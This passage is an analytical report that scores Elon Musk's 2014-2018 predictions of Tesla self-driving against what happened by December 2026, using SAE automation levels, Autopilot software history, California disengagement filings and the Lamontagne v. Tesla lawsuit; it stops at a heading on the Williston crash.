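# Elon Musk's Tesla self-driving predictions, 2014 to 2018, and what happened

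## Autopilot, the levels of automation and how the predictions are scored

Between 2014 and 2018 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, gave several dates by which the company's cars would drive themselves. Highway steering under a driver's supervision arrived in October 2015, within the year Musk had named for it, but Tesla missed every date he gave for a car that needs no supervision. Tesla was running its own taxis unsupervised by the summer of 2026, but as of December 2026 customers who use its self-driving option still have to supervise it.

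Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which keeps the car in its lane and matches its speed to the traffic while the driver remains responsible. Tesla began fitting the sensors in the autumn of 2014 and released the steering software a year later. In October 2016 it added a more expensive option, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which it sold on the promise of autonomous driving. FSD has since expanded well beyond lane-keeping. Tesla's guide for owners, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes a system that changes lanes, turns at intersections, handles roundabouts and works on any type of road, including residential streets. The guide also warns owners that FSD does not replace them as the driver and that they remain responsible for speed and control whether it is on or off.

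Tesla renamed its Full Self-Driving option Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the name misleading (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). In the United States it is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

The equipment underneath has changed several times, and the dates matter because some of Musk's claims concerned only cars built after a particular month:

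- Hardware 1, from the autumn of 2014: one forward camera, a radar, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a computer from the supplier Mobileye.
- Hardware 2, from October 2016: eight cameras and an Nvidia computer, which Tesla (2016) rated at more than 40 times the power of the one before. A revision, Hardware 2.5, followed in August 2017.
- Hardware 3, from the spring of 2019: cameras in the same eight positions, with a chip of Tesla's own design.
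- AI4, also known as Hardware 4, from January 2023: sharper cameras and a faster computer.

Tesla announced that Hardware 2 was sufficient for full self-driving. In October 2026, it had still not settled what it owes the owners of older computers. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company skipped a question that month about upgrades for Hardware 3.

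### Supervision and the SAE levels

Whether a car drives itself depends on what the person inside still has to do. The usual scale of driving automation, published by the engineering association SAE International, is based on how the driving is divided between the person and the system. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines supervising as monitoring the system, correcting it when it acts wrongly and doing any part of the driving it leaves undone. It gives the example of a driver who brakes when cruise control lets the gap to the car in front shrink on a bend.

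A supervising driver is therefore driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands in the lap. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) tells the public nearly the same thing, and *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay explanation of the standard, gives a simpler test, which is that anyone who is supposed to pay attention is still driving. Neglecting the role doesn't change it, so a person watching a film behind the wheel of a car on Autopilot is still driving, though badly.

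SAE's scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time while the driver watches the road. If a Tesla on Autopilot is following its lane on a freeway and a ladder lies across the road ahead, the software may not recognise it. SAE assumes a Level 2 feature will miss some events, so the driver is responsible for spotting the ladder and braking.

A Level 4 system does all of the driving within set limits, which engineers call its operational design domain. The limits can be kinds of road, a district of a city, a top speed, the weather or the time of day. The system also gets the car to safety when something fails or the car nears a limit. For example, if a freeway-only system sounds an alert before the exit and the person in the driver's seat stays asleep, the car pulls onto the shoulder and stops with its hazard lights on.

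Level 5 has no such limits. Someone gets into the back seat in Los Angeles on a rainy night, names a house on a back road in Maine, and the car goes there. The benchmark is a typically skilled human driver, so a flood or a white-out excuses the car as it would excuse a person, and the car then pulls over and waits. (Level 3, at which the car drives but a person must take over on request, hardly figures in what Musk said.)

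A higher level of automation is not always harder to achieve. Airport shuttles have been able to run at Level 4 for decades because they are confined to enclosed tracks. FSD works on nearly every road but is still Level 2 because someone has to watch it.

Forecasts about levels of automation are hard to check because the manufacturer assigns the level. SAE International holds that no set of tests can conclusively verify a level, since it reflects what the designers intend. A prototype intended for Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver is ready to take over. Tesla could therefore have declared a prototype Level 5 in 2017, and nobody could have refuted it by pointing to a road the car failed to manage. The levels help define what a claim means, but what people in the cars had to do is better evidence of whether it came true.

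### What "autonomy" covered

SAE avoids the words "autonomous" and "self-driving". People have used "self-driving" for a car with no driver present, for a car whose occupant does none of the driving, and for a car in which software does any part of it. Interpretations of Tesla's announcements have varied almost as much. In October 2016 The Drive reported that Musk had said the new hardware was fully capable of "Level 5 autonomy". Rebecca Lindland, an analyst at the car-valuation firm Kelley Blue Book, interpreted Tesla's announcement of the same hardware as offering Level 4 with the option of human driving.

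Musk's statements contain at least four different claims. The mildest is that the car will drive most miles with a person watching, which requires only Level 2 automation. His October 2014 forecast of a car "90-percent capable of autopilot" by the next year was a claim of this kind.

If everyone in a car can sleep during the trip, nobody is supervising the driving, so the car has to handle everything it meets on its route, or at least stop safely when it cannot. This requires Level 4 automation on that route.

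A car that drives empty has to do even more, because nobody is aboard to take over where the freeway ends or to plug in the charger. In January 2016, Musk spoke of summoning a car from across the country. An empty car can still be supervised, though. In one SAE example, a driver gets out, holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, and lets go when a dog runs into its path. This is Level 2, even though nobody is in the car. If a person steers and brakes the car remotely over a wireless link, SAE does not count it as driving automation.

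Regulatory approval is a legal matter, separate from what the car can do. According to Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, full autonomy depends both on reliability "far in excess of human drivers", demonstrated over billions of miles, and on regulatory approval, which may take longer in some places.

A car can drive most miles under supervision and still be unsafe to sleep in. On a 100-mile trip with 90 miles of freeway, the driver of a Model S with the late-2015 Autopilot software might steer the five miles at each end and supervise while Autopilot steers the rest. Autopilot would then steer 90 percent of the miles, but the driver could not safely sleep. The same would be true at 99 percent, because a sleeping driver cannot know in advance which mile will need a driver. Musk made much the same point in a 2017 TED talk, saying that nobody should be comfortable dozing in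 a car that crashes one time in a thousand.

The split persists in 2026, now between different Teslas, since a passenger in an unsupervised taxi may doze but an owner using FSD may not. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, judged in August that the company's taxis in Austin seemed to be operating fully autonomously. By early September, Tesla had counted a million unsupervised miles for the service, up sharply in six weeks, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. The service also uses the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in some US cities, and in November Tesla began offering it to a few selected buyers, according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). Yet as Lambert reported, Tesla was still promising unsupervised FSD in customers'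 cars for the following year.

### The scoring rule

Each prediction gets a record with five entries:

1. The date on which Musk made the statement.
2. The claim, restated so that someone could check it: which cars, on which roads, and who (if anyone) has to watch.
3. The deadline.
4. The state of things at the deadline: met, partly met, missed, or cannot be scored.
5. The delay, if the claim came true later.

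Most of the judgment in scoring goes into restating each prediction. This report takes "complete autonomy" to mean that a car makes whole trips with nobody supervising, since anything less would not be complete. If a statement has two possible readings and the context doesn't settle which was meant, the report uses the one that is easier to meet. For example, a claim that Tesla would have a capable car "from a technology standpoint" requires only a working prototype, not a car on sale.

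Each deadline depends on the claim's wording. "Next year" means by 31 December of the following year, and "approximately two years", said in December 2015, means by the end of December 2017. If the claim gives a range, the deadline is the later end. A claim is partly met if it has separable parts and at least one of them was in place at the deadline; coming close does not count. A claim cannot be scored if it has no date or describes nothing observable, as with Musk's remark in June 2016 that autonomous driving was a "basically solved problem". The delay lasts until the claim comes true as worded, so taxis in Austin can end the delay for a claim that a Tesla will drive without supervision somewhere, but not for a claim that it will do so everywhere.

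Musk often said "probably" or "I think". This report records those hedges but still counts a hedged forecast that fails as a miss. One such miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, because someone who is right about 60 percent of the things they call probable will be wrong about four in ten. A run of misses is stronger evidence, since at that rate five independent forecasts would all fail about one time in a hundred (0.4 to the fifth power).

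But Musk's forecasts were not independent, because most of them depended on the same unsolved problem. If it took longer to solve than he expected, those forecasts would all fail together, so a run of misses may be close to a single error repeated. However, he gave the later dates after earlier ones had passed, which makes the repetition harder to excuse.

People sometimes set goals they half expect to miss, so this report records the outcome of every stated goal but counts a goal as a forecast only if the speaker expressed confidence in meeting it. Musk's goal of a drive from Los Angeles to New York with no human touch by the end of 2017 counts because he said he felt "pretty good" about it.

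Some forecasts give separate dates for the technology and its approval, and this report scores each date separately. In June 2016 Musk predicted complete autonomy in less than two years and said regulators would need at least one more. If the technology was not ready by June 2018, slow regulators cannot explain the miss, because they had nothing to approve. If it was ready but the law did not allow it, the forecast about the technology was right. SAE International also separates capability from legality. Under its definitions, a system that can drive on every road in the United States is still Level 5 if the law keeps it out of Canada. When Musk made a forecast conditional on approval and gave no separate date for the technology, it counts as missed only if the car was not ready. If the car was ready but never approved, the forecast cannot be scored.

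This kind of score cannot show what Musk believed. An honest optimist and a salesman who knew better would predict the same dates, and telling them apart takes other evidence, such as testimony or internal documents. A missed date also does not establish that the forecast was foolish when he made it. Judging that requires knowing what well-informed engineers expected at the time and how rival companies' forecasts turned out. The statements are not a random sample either, because they are mostly ones that reporters thought worth printing, which favours bold predictions. A more cautious remark to a smaller audience could easily have gone unrecorded.

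## Musk's dated statements and their outcomes

Ten of Musk's statements between June 2014 and November 2018 are specific enough to score. Tesla missed nine of the deadlines and partly met the tenth. Five of the nine late predictions eventually came true, some only on a lenient reading, and the other four had not come true by December 2026. The table leaves out the Los Angeles to New York demonstration, which Musk promised along with the October 2016 hardware.

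| Statement | Claim, restated | Deadline | At the deadline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | A Tesla goes from highway on-ramp to exit with nobody touching the controls | June 2015 | Missed | More than 3 years |
| October 2014 | Autopilot handles highway travel and 90 percent of miles, with a driver watching | December 2015 | Partly met | Highway part on time |
| October 2014 | A person can sleep in the car until it arrives | October 2020 (approval: October 2023) | Missed | 5 years 3 months |
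| June 2015 | The same, as a technical possibility | June 2018 (approval: June 2021) | Missed | 7 years 7 months |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy on a wide range of roads, safer than a person | December 2017 (approval: from December 2018) | Missed | Not yet true |
| January 2016 | An owner summons a car from across the country, and it charges itself on the way | January 2018 | Missed | Not yet true |
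| June 2016 | Complete autonomy | June 2018 | Missed | 7 years 7 months |
| April 2017 | Someone can buy a Tesla and sleep at the wheel | April 2019 | Missed | Not yet true |
| March 2018 | Self-driving covers all modes of driving | December 2019 | Missed | About 10 months, if supervised driving counts |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | December 2019 | Missed | Not yet true |

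The three predictions that were more than five years late came true in January 2026, when Tesla's taxis in Austin first carried passengers with nobody supervising from inside the car. For those predictions to be true, a Tesla only had to be able to do this somewhere.

### The highway forecasts of 2014

Asked about self-driving at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 June 2014, Musk said he was "confident that in less than a year" a driver could go from on-ramp to exit without touching any controls, according to the rough transcript in Electrek's *Tesla's 2014 Shareholder meeting* (2014). A year later, no customer had automatic steering. Musk told the June 2015 meeting that a few beta testers would get it by the end of that month, the International Business Times reported. Customers got it in October 2015, but keeping to a lane is only part of the trip from on-ramp to exit, and Tesla did not release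 software meant for the whole trip until late 2018.

In October 2014 Musk told CNN Money that a Tesla the next year would "probably be 90 percent capable of autopilot". He said this meant 90 percent of a driver's miles and "for sure highway travel", as quoted in Engadget's *Tesla CEO promises a self-driving model for next year* (2014). A year earlier his deadline for 90 percent had been September 2016, so the new date was nine months sooner.

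Ackerman (2014), in *Musk Promises 90% Autopilot for Teslas in 2015, Doesn't Say How*, complained that the figure could mean either 90 percent of the time on any road, or all highways and some smaller share of everything else. The highway steering Musk forecast was in customers' cars by October 2015, more than two months early. Only people who did nearly all their driving on freeways could reach 90 percent, because the 2015 software was for highways. Musk had said "your miles" to everyone, so the forecast was only partly met.

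Ackerman also doubted that a car could cope at night, in bad weather or on roads with faded lane markings, and asked what it would do if it needed to hand control back to a driver who had fallen asleep. Tesla avoided the last problem by keeping the driver responsible throughout, which is largely why the highway part could arrive on time.

### Sleeping in the car

Musk gave a later date for sleeping in the car, telling Bloomberg TV in October 2014 that nobody could yet sleep in a Tesla but that people would be able to in "maybe five or six years". He said regulators would probably need another two or three years to approve it because they would want the car to be much safer than a human driver, according to the interview text in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Elon Musk: True Autonomous Driving is 5-6 Years Away*. The technology was therefore due by October 2020 and approval by October 2023.

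He also said in that interview that a couple of years earlier he would have guessed ten years. In June 2015 he told shareholders that sleeping in the car would be "technically possible in approximately three years", but acknowledged that the sensors in the cars then on sale were not good enough for it. According to Electrek's notes of the meeting, he allowed another one to three years for regulators. In December he shortened his forecast for the technology to two years.

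At Stanford in October 2015, Musk suggested measuring progress in AI by whether one's predictions are "going further out or coming closer in", according to Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk drops his prediction of full autonomous driving* (2015). By that measure progress was rapid, since his predicted date for full autonomy moved from October 2020 to December 2017 in the 14 months to December 2015.

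Musk made the December forecast in an interview with Korosec (2015), *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*. He thought Tesla had "all the pieces" and needed only to refine them and make them work "across a huge number of environments". He called the result level 4, which was the top level on the scale the US road-safety regulator then used. He also required the car to have fewer accidents than a person. Self-driving taxis in a few cities do not meet that description, so the forecast has not yet come true.

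Musk acknowledged that the problem was difficult. Dismissing the hacker George Hotz, who had built a self-driving car in his garage, he said that "demoware is easy; production software is hard" and that a short program could not cover the world's "8 billion corner cases". He estimated that the job would take thousands of people two years. But Electrek noted that, at the Autopilot launch that October, Tesla had said about 50 people worked on the software and 100 on the hardware, in addition to the engineers at its supplier Mobileye. If Musk meant "thousands" literally, his two-year forecast depended on a far larger effort than Tesla was making.

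Musk's next forecasts looked about as far ahead as his earlier ones. In January 2016 he predicted that owners would be able to summon a car from across the country in two years. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* points out that this was a forecast about a consumer product, so a one-off demonstration on a chosen route could not have fulfilled it. In June 2016 he predicted that the technology would be ready in under two years, which Bloomberg's Stone (2016), in *Musk's Future*, reported under a headline about driverless roads by 2019. That forecast set no upper limit on the wait for approval, so only its date for the technology can be scored.

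At TED in April 2017, the host asked Musk when, regulation aside, someone could buy a Tesla, take their hands off the wheel and go to sleep. Musk said about two years, according to the transcript, *Elon Musk: The future we're building – and boring*. The question was about cars people could buy, so taxis do not count here either.

Musk's forecast in Fortune had a deadline of December 2017. That month he told an AI conference that self-driving would be safer than a human driver in three years, according to the timeline in *Tesla Autonomy Day* (Dennin, 2019). He had made "safer than a person" part of his definition of autonomy in 2015, so after two years of work his estimate was a year longer than when he started. He became more optimistic again in 2018. In March he said that self-driving would cover all modes of driving by the end of 2019, and in November he told the journalist Kara Swisher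 that Tesla would get to full self-driving "next year", as "a generalized solution".

The March statement can be read as a claim about supervised driving, but even then Tesla missed the date, because its software for city streets didn't reach the first few test users until October 2020. The November statement is harder to read that way, since "full" implies little or no role for a supervising driver.

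Musk's later forecasts make it very unlikely that Tesla had a secret prototype that met some of these dates. When he spoke to Swisher, four deadlines for full autonomy or something close to it had already passed, and he still described it as something Tesla would achieve. In April 2019, he expected people to be able to stop paying attention by the second quarter of 2020.

### How fast the dates slipped

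One way to measure slippage is to divide the number of months a predicted date moved by the number of months between the two predictions. The result is 0 if the date stays the same and 1 if it moves back a month for every month that passes. In December 2015, Musk's predicted date for self-driving was December 2017. In November 2018, 35 months later, it was December 2019. The date had moved 24 months, so the slippage was 24/35, or about 0.69.

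On that trend the goal was still getting closer, by about a third of a month each month. The remaining 13 months would have taken about 41, and full self-driving would have arrived in the spring of 2022. But the result depends heavily on the choice of forecasts:

| First forecast (due date) | Second forecast (due date) | Due date moved | Months between | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 (December 2017) | November 2018 (December 2019) | 24 months later | 35 | 0.69 |
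| June 2015 (June 2018) | November 2018 (December 2019) | 18 months later | 41 | 0.44 |
| October 2014 (October 2020) | November 2018 (December 2019) | 10 months earlier | 49 | −0.20 |
| November 2018 (December 2019) | December 2026 (December 2027) | 96 months later | 97 | 0.99 |

In October 2014, Musk predicted that people would be able to sleep in the car in five or six years. Counting six years, the date he gave Swisher in November 2018 was ten months earlier than his original one, so there was no slippage. Counting five, it was two months later. The measured slippage also depends on which forecast is used as the starting point. Critics can start from December 2015, when Musk's forecast was most aggressive, and defenders from October 2014, when it was most cautious.

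The last row uses a forecast that Musk made to shareholders on 3 December 2026. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he was 99 percent confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". The wording differs from that of his November 2018 forecast, but both predict a system that works generally in the following year. In the eight years between the two forecasts, the predicted date for a general solution moved back by almost exactly as long, even though Tesla's cars improved a great deal.

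### Taxis and customers' cars in December 2026

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. It first ran cars without a monitor in January 2026. Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the December shareholder meeting, gives 22 January as the start of the period that Tesla's safety report covers. By December the service was running driverless cars in eight cities: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida.

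The service areas range from about 24 square miles in Tampa to 690 in Austin. In October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the taxis kept to low-speed routes and largely stayed off highways. Lambert put the total at nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, while Sina Auto's figure for December is 10 million. The fleet was growing quickly, so the increase may be real, but the larger figure would be misleading if it included the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's taxis still have safety drivers.

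Tesla owners are still waiting for unsupervised driving. Asked in April 2026 when it would reach customers' cars, Musk replied "I'm just guessing here" and suggested the fourth quarter, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Aims for Q4 Unsupervised FSD Release to Customers* (2026). In October Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, moved the target to the second quarter of 2027. Lambert explains that Tesla will first let owners add their cars to its taxi fleet, so a car would drive unsupervised only where the taxis already run. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, adds that Tesla had not explained what owners would earn or how insurance would work.

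### Did regulators cause the delay?

Musk usually distinguished between when the technology would be ready and when regulators would approve it, and Tesla missed the technology dates. In December 2015 he agreed with California's plan to keep fully driverless cars off public roads for the time being, telling Korosec that "the data is not yet there". Texas has allowed cars with no human driver since September 2017, before any of the full-autonomy deadlines in the table. Tesla did not run its taxis unsupervised there until 2026.

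Regulation now matters in some places, but this does not excuse the failed forecasts of 2014 to 2018. California requires a safety driver in Tesla's Bay Area taxis, although Lambert attributes this to Tesla's unwillingness to give the state the data it demands from operators of more automated cars. The need for approval abroad could also delay the worldwide service Musk forecasts for 2027.

### Hedges and the investors' lawsuit

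Musk hedged most of the forecasts, and Tesla sometimes added a formal warning. Before Musk spoke at the 2014 shareholder meeting, the company's deputy general counsel told the audience that forward-looking statements were predictions and that results could differ materially.

Musk's hedges may have carried some information. His most tentative forecast of full autonomy, "maybe five or six years", was also the least wrong, since the first unsupervised taxi rides came a little over 11 years later, not quite twice the longer figure. Eleven years after he forecast complete autonomy in "approximately two years", it has not arrived in the form he described. But a hedge about timing should allow for errors in both directions, and Tesla did not reach full autonomy before any of the dates he forecast.

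In February 2023, investors filed *Lamontagne v. Tesla* in federal court in California, alleging that Musk had committed securities fraud through statements that misled them about when the cars would drive themselves. The judge dismissed the suit in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery". The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could try again.

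Puffery is a legal term for praise or optimism so vague that a reasonable investor would not rely on it, such as a chief executive's remark that the company has a bright future. A judge can rule that a statement is puffery, and so cannot support a fraud claim, without deciding whether it came true. The ruling protects Tesla from liability but does not show that the forecasts were accurate. It also makes it hard to credit Musk with foresight, because the judge found the statements too vague to rely on.

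### Late, but delivered?

At an investor event in April 2019, Musk said of his predictions, "Sometimes I'm not on time", and added, "But I get it done." He was partly right. Tesla now carries passengers without a driver in eight cities, using cameras and no lidar (the laser sensors that most rivals rely on), which many people doubted it would ever do.

That is a weak defence of the forecasts, though. Four of the ten claims have not come true at any date, including the two that mattered most to owners, sleeping at the wheel of a car they had bought and summoning it from across the country. At the same April 2019 event, Dennin reports, Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year "for sure". On 4 December 2026, Texas, which has most of the cities where Tesla runs driverless taxis, had just under 2,000 Tesla taxis on its register. Counting late arrivals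 as successes also ignores the dates, but a buyer in 2017 who expected to own the car for six or seven years needed to know whether "two years" meant two or ten.

### What others expected

Others in industry and academia shared Musk's optimism. In September 2013 Mercedes-Benz said it would have autonomous cars on sale by 2020, Digital Trends reported. It missed its target too. Its first system that let drivers stop watching the road went on sale in 2022 and worked only in slow motorway traffic in Germany. Uber's cars in Pittsburgh had safety drivers, but in May 2017 Pablo Durango-Cohen, an engineering professor at Northwestern University, cited them as fully autonomous when he told Jenkins (2017) that Tesla's planned cross-country drive would be "easy".

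Google did better than Tesla at meeting its forecast. Korosec reported in 2015 that Google hoped to commercialise its driverless car by 2020. In October 2020 Waymo, the separate company formed from Google's self-driving project, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public near Phoenix. Musk's October 2014 forecast that the technology would be ready by 2020 was in line with Google's. By December 2015 he was promising that complete autonomy would arrive about two years before Google's target, although Google was already testing a prototype designed to replace the driver and Tesla had released automatic steering only two months earlier.

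## What Autopilot could do at the time: software releases, test filings and crash investigations

Tesla's first automatic steering worked within one lane of a highway. Tesla released it on 14 October 2015 in Version 7.0 of its software, for as many as 60,000 Model S owners, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (2015). The car also changed lanes when the driver tapped the indicator stalk. It could parallel park, but Quartz noted that it could do so only beside a kerb.

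Other carmakers had already shown similar systems. Robohub's *Tesla sends highway cruise update to recent Model S owners* (2015) described the release as essentially lane keeping plus adaptive cruise control, and called lane changes the notable addition. Drivers had to check behind them before each lane change. The car's ultrasonic sensors reached only 16 feet, according to GPS World's *Tesla Rolls Out Autopilot*. A vehicle coming up from behind 20 mph faster than the car covers that distance in about half a second.

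Fortune (2015) reported that Musk called the software a beta and urged "great caution". Digital Trends quoted him as saying that it worked "almost to the point where you can take your hands off".

The owner's manual required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, but the software enforced this loosely. By the spring of 2016, a driver on a straight road could let go for one to five minutes above 45 mph before the first warning, and indefinitely at lower speeds. These timings come from *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Florida that May. The manual also limited automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but drivers could switch it on wherever the car detected lane markings. In September 2016, Tesla cut the longest wait above 45 mph to three minutes.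 It also began locking drivers out of automatic steering after three warnings, for an hour or until they restarted the car.

### New cars that did less, 2016 and 2017

Teslas bought in the last weeks of 2016 had fewer driver-assistance features than those sold the year before. In October, when Musk announced that new cars would have hardware sufficient for full self-driving, Tesla disclosed in a statement reprinted by Auto Service World that they would temporarily lack automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control. Business Insider explained that cars already on the road kept their features.

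Tesla had to rewrite and validate the software for the new equipment. Until it did, drivers of Hardware 2 cars had to steer, brake and keep a safe distance themselves. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, pointed out that even a $20,000 Toyota Corolla came with safety features that these cars lacked. It bought a Model S that December, on the assurance that emergency braking would work by the end of the year.

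The convenience features came back first. Tesla sent its new Autopilot software to most Hardware 2 cars in late January 2017, about a month late, according to Electrek's *Tesla had 4 self-driving Model X prototypes last year*. In March it released version 8.1, which let the cars steer themselves within a lane at up to 80 mph, Fortune (2017) reported. Drivers were again supervising the steering instead of doing it themselves, but the cars still had no automatic emergency braking to back them up.

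On 26 April 2017, Consumer Reports cut the Model S's score from 87 to 85, dropping it from first to third among ultraluxury cars. Tesla began rolling out emergency braking the same day, but Consumer Reports found that it worked only up to 28 mph, compared with 90 mph on the older cars. That month, Musk told his TED audience that people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

Highway-speed braking returned by late July, when Fortune (2017) reported that the Model S had regained its top ranking. Tesla was therefore nearly four months late with low-speed braking and as much as seven months late with the full version. According to Consumer Reports, Tesla later switched the feature off again in some new cars while it validated another hardware change.

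Tesla argued that it would be "morally wrong" to release safety features before they were ready. That is a good reason to hold back unfinished software, but it doesn't justify having promised it by December. The delay is also a reason to doubt Musk's larger forecasts, because Tesla needed nine months to give cars with the new hardware the functions its older cars already had, even though it said the new hardware was capable of far more.

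Consumer Reports wanted Tesla to drop the Autopilot name, disable automatic steering and stop testing beta software on customers, according to The Truth About Cars' *Consumer Reports Downgrades Tesla Models Over Safety Concerns* (2017).

### Navigate on Autopilot, October 2018

Tesla began sending Navigate on Autopilot to US owners on 26 October 2018. It was the first release meant for a whole highway trip. It guided the car from on-ramp to off-ramp under the driver's supervision, taking interchanges and exits, according to the Tesla announcement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Tesla rolling out new navigation feature for Autopilot* (2018). It also suggested lane changes to pass slower traffic, and owners could set how readily it suggested them, from "Mild" to "Mad Max".

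At first, drivers had to confirm each suggested lane change with the turn stalk (Autoblog, 2018), so a trip could still involve touching the controls. Musk had predicted in 2014 that this would soon be unnecessary. According to Electrek, he said Tesla needed about 10 million more miles of driving before its cars could start lane changes themselves.

In April 2019, Tesla made it optional for drivers to confirm lane changes suggested by Navigate on Autopilot. By then customers had driven more than 66 million miles with the feature and completed more than 9 million suggested lane changes, according to Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019). That is about one lane change every seven miles. The count leaves out suggestions that drivers refused, and the number of refusals would be a better guide to how often the software suggested a bad lane change.

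The reviewer in Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Navigate On Autopilot' Is A Step In The Right Direction* tested Navigate on Autopilot for an hour in a Model 3 and considered it an improvement. The reviewer also praised the on-screen notice that the feature "does not make your Model 3 autonomous". A later edition of the owner's manual, Tesla's *Navigate on Autopilot*, warns drivers never to depend on the feature to choose the right lane at an exit. When the car leaves the highway, it sounds a chime and goes back to ordinary lane steering, which keeps the car in its lane but does not follow the route.

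This highway feature was the most advanced Autopilot software customers had in November 2018, when Musk predicted that a general solution to self-driving would arrive the following year.

### Tesla's test filings in California

Tesla's prototypes could have been much more capable than its customers' cars. Companies with a permit to test autonomous cars on California's public roads must report every year how far the cars drove and how often a person had to take over, so the state's records give a partial view of the prototypes. The reporting year normally ends in November.

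| Reporting year | Tesla's autonomous miles in California | Disengagements |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | None stated | None reported |
| 2016 | 550 | 182 |
| 2017 | 0 | None |
| 2018 | 0 | None |
| 2019 | 12.2 | None |

Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, observed that the 2015 filing meant either that Tesla had done no public testing in the state or that its cars were flawless. The next filing makes the second explanation very unlikely. Four Model X prototypes drove 550 miles in 2016 with 182 disengagements, or about 3 miles per disengagement. (Electrek counted 168, which would make it 3.3.)

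Waymo drove 635,868 miles in California in the same period with 124 disengagements, or about one every 5,100 miles. Taken at face value, the figures mean that Waymo's cars went some 1,700 times as far between disengagements as Tesla's.

That ratio does not measure how much better Waymo's system was, because companies apply California's reporting rule differently. The rule counts a disengagement when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take over immediately. Waymo (2016) told the state that its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. When a test driver had chosen to take over, Waymo's engineers could replay the event in a simulator to predict what the car would have done. Waymo reported only the technical failures and the takeovers it judged necessary for safety. Harris reports that, by Waymo's own calculation,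 the car would have hit something in nine of the 124 cases if the driver had done nothing.

Differences in how the companies counted takeovers probably explain only part of the gap. Even if Waymo had counted 10,000 takeovers, its cars would have averaged about 64 miles between them, roughly 20 times Tesla's figure.

The companies also drove in different conditions. BMW reported one disengagement in 638 miles, on a freeway in clear weather, while Mercedes-Benz reported 336 in 673 miles, all on city streets. According to BloombergNEF, industry analysts considered the filings an imperfect measure because of these differences and because most companies also tested elsewhere. Tesla told the state that it tested in simulation, in laboratories, on test tracks and on public roads around the world. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which collects the reports, also cautions that they are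 not designed for comparison.

Tesla's 550 miles were especially unrepresentative. According to Consumer Watchdog's *In The Self Driving Car Race, Waymo Looks To Be Way Out*, Tesla drove 96 percent of them in three rainy days in October 2016, probably while filming a promotional video. If a crew repeats one route until it gets a clean take, a single difficult junction can produce dozens of disengagements. The filing therefore doesn't show how Tesla's software would have performed over a year of varied driving. But it does show that the prototypes needed a person to take over about every three miles in the month Tesla announced its self-driving hardware.

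Tesla then reported no autonomous driving in California for 2017 or 2018. CleanTechnica's *Annual Autonomous Car Disengagement Report Shows Waymo & GM Leading The Pack* (2018) covers 2017, the year for which Musk had promised an autonomous drive from Los Angeles to New York. Tesla's deputy general counsel confirmed the lack of autonomous miles in 2018, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports no autonomous miles in California again*. Test cars from all companies drove about 2.05 million miles in the state in the 2018 reporting year, according to the California DMV (2019). Tesla reported 12.2 miles for 2019, all from a single demonstration run around Palo Alto, according to Electrek.

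The zeros mean that Tesla reported no tests in California of a car it was prepared to call autonomous. It may still have been developing self-driving software there. Electrek noted that the company had a "full self-driving program" for employees at the time. If Tesla treated the cars in that program as driver assistance, with the employee supervising, their miles would not have counted as autonomous.

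### What data from customers' cars can show

Tesla replied that it had a much larger source of data than any test fleet. By early 2017 it had collected more than 300 million miles of data from customers driving with Autopilot on. It also ran new software in "shadow mode". Electrek explained that in this mode the software runs in the background without moving the controls, and Tesla records what it would have done. In a letter about its 2017 testing, Tesla told California that this gave it billions of miles of real driving to learn from. Tesla also wrote in the letter, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted, that customers' cars "are not autonomous vehicles" under California law.

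The data were valuable for development because a fleet of that size encounters faded markings, odd junctions and debris far more often than four prototypes do. Shadow mode can also identify where the software and the driver disagree, so engineers can work on those cases.

However, shadow mode cannot directly show what would have happened if the software had been driving. Suppose the software would have steered slightly left on a bend while the driver kept straight. The car follows the driver, so the next camera image comes from the driver's path, and Tesla never sees whether the software would have corrected the error or drifted into the next lane. A simulator can estimate the outcome, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the simulator.

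Miles driven with Autopilot on have a different weakness as evidence because a person was supervising. If a car went a thousand miles without a crash, the software might have made no serious mistakes, or it might have made ten that the driver corrected. To learn how the car would perform unsupervised, Tesla would have to know which takeovers prevented a crash.

### The crash at Williston

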